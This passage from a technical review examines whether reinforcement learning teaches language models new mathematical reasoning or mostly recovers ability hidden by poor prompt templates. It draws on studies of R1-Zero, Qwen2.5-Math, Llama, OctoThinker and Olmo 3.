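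Liu and colleagues also experimented on Qwen2-Math-7B, which is older than any reasoning model. They report its AIME scores but not how often it reflected before or after training, so the experiment cannot show that reflection was new. A base model can reflect without training on transcripts from reasoning models. Liu and colleagues found "let's think again" in answers from DeepSeek-Math-7B, which dates from early 2024, months before OpenAI's o1.

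### Reflection in pretraining and the word "wait"

Two studies looked for reflection in pretrained models more directly. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI gave models a chain of reasoning that led to a wrong answer and tested whether they could still solve the problem. Some chains came from other models and some from the model under test. The researchers found reflection consistently during pretraining. Their test measured whether a model can recover from errors supplied to it, in one example with "Wait," added to the prompt, but not how often it reconsiders unprompted. To study that, *From Emergence to Control* (2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version fine-tuned on R1's output. The pretrained model reflected spontaneously on MATH-500, but only rarely and far less often than the fine-tuned version. Even so, its internal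 activations already distinguished reflective from non-reflective contexts.

*Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) argues that reflection can't by itself define an aha moment if it is present at epoch 0. The paper also draws attention to R1-Zero's human-like tone. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of the most famous part of that tone, the word "wait", by counting it in the output of 120 models and checkpoints. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning to a base model that practically never used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the 18 the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero used it four times in 2.4 million tokens. The exception started from Qwen3-4B-Base, and the rate rose from one use in 434,190 tokens to 0.29 per 1,000.

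More often, the word comes from training data. In Olmo 3, it appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own version of GRPO, the rate fell slightly, so the increase also depends on the training recipe. Their evidence covers reinforcement learning on models of up to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3-Base is about twenty times larger, but R1-Zero probably inherited the word too, given Liu and colleagues' Pascal's triangle example.

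The Mistral-Small-24B model from *SimpleRL-Zoo* is one of the 17 models that did not start using "wait". These models did not adopt other openers, such as "hold on" or "let me check", in its place. Together with GPT-4o's labels, this suggests that a model can learn to check its work without adopting R1's phrasing.

These labels may be unreliable. Kou and colleagues had experts judge whether 60 sentences from Olmo 3 revised earlier work. By the experts' labels, the rate of revision rose from 1.3% before reinforcement learning to 15.9% afterwards. By one language model's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second model's labels roughly matched the experts'. The first model overcounted revision in the base model, so the same error would not explain why GPT-4o found almost none in Mistral's base model.

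### Whether reflection improves answers

Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection helps R1-Zero. They took the questions on which at least one of its eight answers contained reflection and sampled 100 answers to each. For each question, they compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate.

This is weak evidence that reflection is useless. R1-Zero scores 95.9% on MATH-500, so both groups were probably almost always right on many questions of this kind, and a tie counts as no improvement. The model may also reflect mainly when an attempt is going badly. If rechecking raised the success rate of such attempts from 20% to 70%, they would still do worse than attempts that went smoothly. The test also doesn't measure how reflection affects training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reflection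 might help the model explore and find correct solutions to learn from, even if it adds little to the finished model's accuracy.

Kou and colleagues ran a more controlled test on Olmo 3. They gave the model the opening steps of a correct solution, or the same steps with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47.1% of the faulty openings and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. Training therefore made the model write "wait" more often and made the word a better signal of an error. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning can make reflection more useful, at least for noticing arithmetic errors, although Kou and colleagues did not measure whether the model then fixed them.

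Other studies that Kou and colleagues review have mixed findings. Kang and colleagues (2025) found that reflection after a first answer mostly confirms it, and Wang and colleagues (2025) found that suppressing words like "wait" does little harm to trained models' performance. Boppana and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found that changes of direction in the text occur where probes of a model's internal activations detect a shift in its beliefs.

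The nearest evidence on the value of reflection during training concerns only the word "wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with "Wait", after which the model used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it no longer used "wait" in its answers, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The gain did not depend on the word, but a "Wait" at the start of every sentence may not have marked any real reconsideration.

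## How much of the reinforcement learning gain is recovery from a bad template

A template that lowers a model's starting score makes the training that follows look more effective. To measure this, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with Dr. GRPO under the R1 template, the Qwen-Math template and no template. They repeated each run with four sets of questions:

- **ORZ:** 57,000 varied problems from AIME and several larger collections
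- **MATH:** 12,000 high-school competition problems
- **GSM:** 8,000 grade-school problems
- **ASDiv:** 2,000 problems that need only basic arithmetic

### Different starts, similar finishes

After training on a suitable question set, the model averaged about 40% on the five benchmarks under every template. Before training, it averaged 7.9% with the R1 template, 24.2% with the Qwen-Math template and 33.1% with no template. Training therefore seems to have added about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen-Math template and 7 with no template.

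Liu and colleagues conclude that templates destroy the model's ability before reinforcement learning reconstructs it, and that researchers should be more cautious about claiming huge gains from pure reinforcement learning. The advice is sound, but "destroy" is too strong. A template doesn't change the model's weights, so removing it restores the ability. Training teaches the model to use that ability with the template in place.

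The choice of questions mattered most under the R1 template, where scores levelled off lower after training on narrow question sets. Under the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM gave the best result and nearly doubled the model's score, even though GSM's grade-school questions are much easier than those in the benchmarks. Such questions can hardly teach competition mathematics, so this is good evidence that training mostly strengthened skills the model already had. However, the paper reports no repeat runs, so GSM's lead over the other sets could be due to chance.

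The R1 result fits this account less well and suggests that recovering from a bad template can take real learning. If the template only hid the model's ability, a few thousand easy questions might be enough to restore it fully. Liu and colleagues argue that a model badly mismatched with its template has to get most of its improvement from the training itself, which then needs broad coverage. Another possibility is that a model trained on easy sums in an unfamiliar format learns to write short answers, which are of little use on harder problems.

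### Recalculating the 7B model's gain

The choice of baseline also affects the measured gain of the team's best model, Oat-Zero-7B. The team trained it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder MATH questions, using the Qwen-Math template, in 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The table compares its scores with the untrained model's. "Share recovered" is the part of the total gain that the untrained model achieves just by dropping the template.

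| Benchmark | Untrained, Qwen-Math template | Untrained, no template | After training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 43.3 | 12% |
| AMC | 38.6 | 45.8 | 62.7 | 30% |
| MATH-500 | 50.6 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 63% |
| Minerva Math | 9.9 | 21.3 | 30.1 | 56% |
| OlympiadBench | 16.6 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 74% |
| Average | 26.5 | 38.2 | 51.4 | 47% |

The average rises by 24.9 points over the baseline with the Qwen-Math template and by 13.2 points over the baseline without a template. The 11.7-point difference, or 47% of the apparent gain, is recovery from the bad template. For the 1.5B model, which finishes at 42.1%, recovery accounts for 8.9 of 17.9 points, or 50%.

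AIME strongly affects the 7B result because it has only 30 problems but counts for a fifth of the average. The trained model solves 13 of them, and the untrained model solves 6 without a template. That difference of seven problems accounts for 4.7 of the 13.2 points that remain after the correction. Without AIME, the recovered share rises to 56%. Wu and colleagues also found that recall inflated this model's score most on AIME 2024, so some of the seven additional correct answers may be remembered ones that training made more likely.

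These percentages compare only scores, and Liu and colleagues don't report whether the trained model solves the same problems that the untrained model solves without a template. The untrained model might also score higher with a prompt that nobody tried, in which case recovery would account for a larger share of the gain.

### Rewards that ignore the answer

Training with a reward that ignores correctness gives another estimate of how much of the gain is recovery from a bad template. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, followed up the template finding by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a format reward. The reward was 1 whenever a program could extract a final answer from the model's text, right or wrong. The average in the table covers Liu and colleagues' five benchmarks and AIME 2025.

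| Training | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Bonus for varied output, no reward, 20 steps | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| Format reward, 1,209 questions | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| Correctness reward, one question | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Correctness reward, 1,209 questions | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Training with the format reward alone produces 61% of the average gain from the full training set. The resulting model scores 65.0% on MATH-500, close to the 61.8% that Liu and colleagues measured for the same model before training and without a template. The two teams' tests differ in some details, but both results suggest that much of the early gain comes from fixing the same weakness.

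That weakness involves more than missing answer boxes. Wang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each MATH-500 response contained the right answer anywhere, and the accuracy before training was almost unchanged, at 35.8%. About 40% of the untrained model's responses ended in repetition. The model often failed to reach a correct answer, and training it to produce any final answer at all made it finish more of its solutions.

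The single question is about the wind pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do nearly all of it and had trouble mainly with the last step, the cube root of 2,048. The answer key gives 12.8, though 12.7 is more accurate. The question contains almost no new mathematics, yet training on it produced 95% of the full set's gain. It also beat the format reward by about six points, so rewarding correct answers does more than fix the format. This extra improvement could still come from making better use of existing skills.

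A good prompt can produce much of the gain from reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues put the sail question and a solution written by the model itself into the prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose from 22.4% to 37.4%. Reinforcement learning on that question raised it to 40.2%, so the prompt alone gave 84% of the gain. For the 1.5B model, the prompt gave only 45% of the gain. With four standard examples from Alibaba's evaluation code in the prompt instead, the 7B model averaged 21.7%, so a baseline can depend heavily on which examples the prompt contains.

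Only about 2% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's responses contained repetition, so training had less to repair. Training on all 1,209 questions raised its average only from 17.5% to 19.8%. The recovery account predicts this small gain, although Llama may also just be worse at mathematics.

### Adding mathematics to Llama

Liu and colleagues tested whether pretraining explains the difference between model families by running reinforcement learning on three versions of Llama-3.2-3B, using the R1 template. The first was Meta's original. The second had been pretrained further on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web text. The third, NuminaQA, was the FineMath model trained for two more passes over questions from NuminaMath-1.5, each joined directly to its solution, to imitate what the team suspects Alibaba did with Qwen2.5.

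| Model | Average before reinforcement learning | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| FineMath version | 6.0 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| NuminaQA version | 0.14 | 20.7 | 20.6 |

The original Llama gained little from reinforcement learning, and extra training on mathematics raised the score it could reach. After reinforcement learning, the NuminaQA version scored higher than Meta's instruction-tuned model, which scores 17.1%. Its starting score was similar to the 0.0% that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gets under the R1 template. A model trained on bare questions and answers might well score this low when the prompt begins by describing a conversation.

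The experiment fits the pretraining hypothesis but can't isolate the effect of the question-and-answer format, because the NuminaQA model was also trained on new mathematical content, much of it from competitions like those in the benchmarks. A fairer test would train two models on the same problems and solutions, with the solution directly after the question for one model and in a different layout for the other. The paper also doesn't report the NuminaQA model's score without a template, which is the baseline it recommends, even though this is the experiment that most resembles Qwen2.5's suspected history. If the model could already average 15% on bare questions, most of its 20.6-point gain would be recovery.

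Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, varied Llama's training data in more detail. They mid-trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20 billion tokens of different data mixtures, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. Without mid-training, the model learned to begin with an empty answer box and then repeat itself up to the length limit. With FineMath, it improved only marginally and repeated itself in a similar way. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a more carefully refined collection of mathematical web pages, helped a great deal. FineMath may have helped less here than in Liu et al.'s experiments because the two teams used different prompts, algorithms and amounts of training.

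Wang and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and answers. After reinforcement learning, models trained on short worked solutions did no better than those trained on web text alone, unless the mixture also contained about 1% general instruction data. Solutions with longer reasoning helped considerably but made training unstable. Questions derived from collections such as MATH worked better than those extracted from general web pages.

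These results suggest that putting answers after questions is not enough to make a model respond well to reinforcement learning. The content and its similarity to the test clearly matter. Format may still have a separate effect, which the team lists as future work.

The best OctoThinker model, mid-trained on 220 billion tokens in two stages, matched Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning. The gap between the families therefore comes largely from training data. The experiments also showed that a model's starting score is not always a good guide to what it can learn. Versions with 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training performed about equally well before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion version did better afterwards.

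### Olmo 3 and its open training data

Olmo 3 is a better model for testing these explanations because outsiders can inspect its training data. When the Allen Institute for AI applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model in 2025, its researchers confirmed that simple prompts greatly outperformed the usual templates with "think" tags. They attribute this to having left most special formatting out of the training data. Liu and colleagues suspect a different cause in Qwen2.5, but either cause would lead to the same kind of mismatch.

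The researchers chose a prompt for each subject by its pass@k score before training and removed special formatting from the test prompts. They also removed training questions that overlapped with the pretraining or test data. Olmo 3 still improved strongly on AIME 2024 and 2025, quickly over the first few hundred steps and then slowly. Its pass@32 score also rose. Since the researchers had already looked for a good prompt, recovery from a bad one is unlikely to explain most of this gain.

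The Olmo 3 team then replaced the correctness reward with random rewards. Scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark, whereas random rewards had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores. This makes hidden memorisation and simple format repair less likely explanations of Olmo 3's improvement. It doesn't show that the model learned new kinds of reasoning, because a correctness reward can also make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

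### What is left after recovery

If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up when given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems with images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. Liu and colleagues' model, Oat-Zero-7B, started nearly 30% ahead of its base model but fell behind as attempts increased.

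In the mathematics tests, the base models were given the same kind of prompt as the trained ones, with no solved examples. Over many attempts they caught up despite any template mismatch, which strengthens the result. Some of their correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge clearly. They also tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, and it stayed well ahead of the base model at every number of attempts. Pass@k can therefore detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

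But most users want a correct answer on the first try, and the trained models do better at that. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied where this improvement comes from. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", while the base model often started calculating at once or continued the chat template. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%, or 35% of the way to the trained model's score.

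Adding the extra word is close to changing the template, since it only alters the text that the model continues. The exact share of the gain is uncertain because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied by about two points between runs. Still, the result suggests that a poor start accounts for some of the gain in a newer Qwen model too.

Zhang and colleagues then compared both models' top choices for each next token. They used the trained model's choice where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, and sampled from the base model elsewhere. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Choices after the opening added 5.2 points, more than the opening itself. When the researchers kept "Alright" but used the base model's top choice wherever the models disagreed, the score reached only 14.7%. Forcing "Wait" at fixed places reduced the score to 4.5%. The trained model had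 evidently learned which choices to make in a particular solution, a real improvement that a better template can't easily provide.

With 256 attempts, however, the base and trained models both solved about 61% of the problems. The trained model had stayed ahead past 64 attempts, so Olmo 3's improvement at 32 attempts doesn't rule out the base model catching up with more. Mixing the two models' choices solved 67.5%, but Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't establish that reinforcement learning creates reasoning paths unavailable to the base model.

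In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it usually fails, provided the reward is detailed enough. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME 2025 problem, which it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. A right-or-wrong reward raised the success rate to only 10.2%. When they also gave partial credit for five steps in the solution, the rate reached 92.2%, and some of the model's solutions differed from the reference derivation.

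This shows that right-or-wrong rewards can be the bottleneck, but the model didn't quite learn from nothing. It could already solve the problem occasionally, with a 3.9% success rate, and the researchers supplied much of the missing guidance by deciding which steps to reward. When they first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, its success rate fell to zero and neither reward restored it, though the detailed reward did teach the model some of the intermediate steps.

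Clay and colleagues also found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards improved it when they used 100 mathematics problems, but helped little or not at all when they used 10,000 varied chat prompts. When they trained an instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%. Like Wu and colleagues, they think such training strengthens what a model already tends to write, which in Qwen2.5-Math was often correct.
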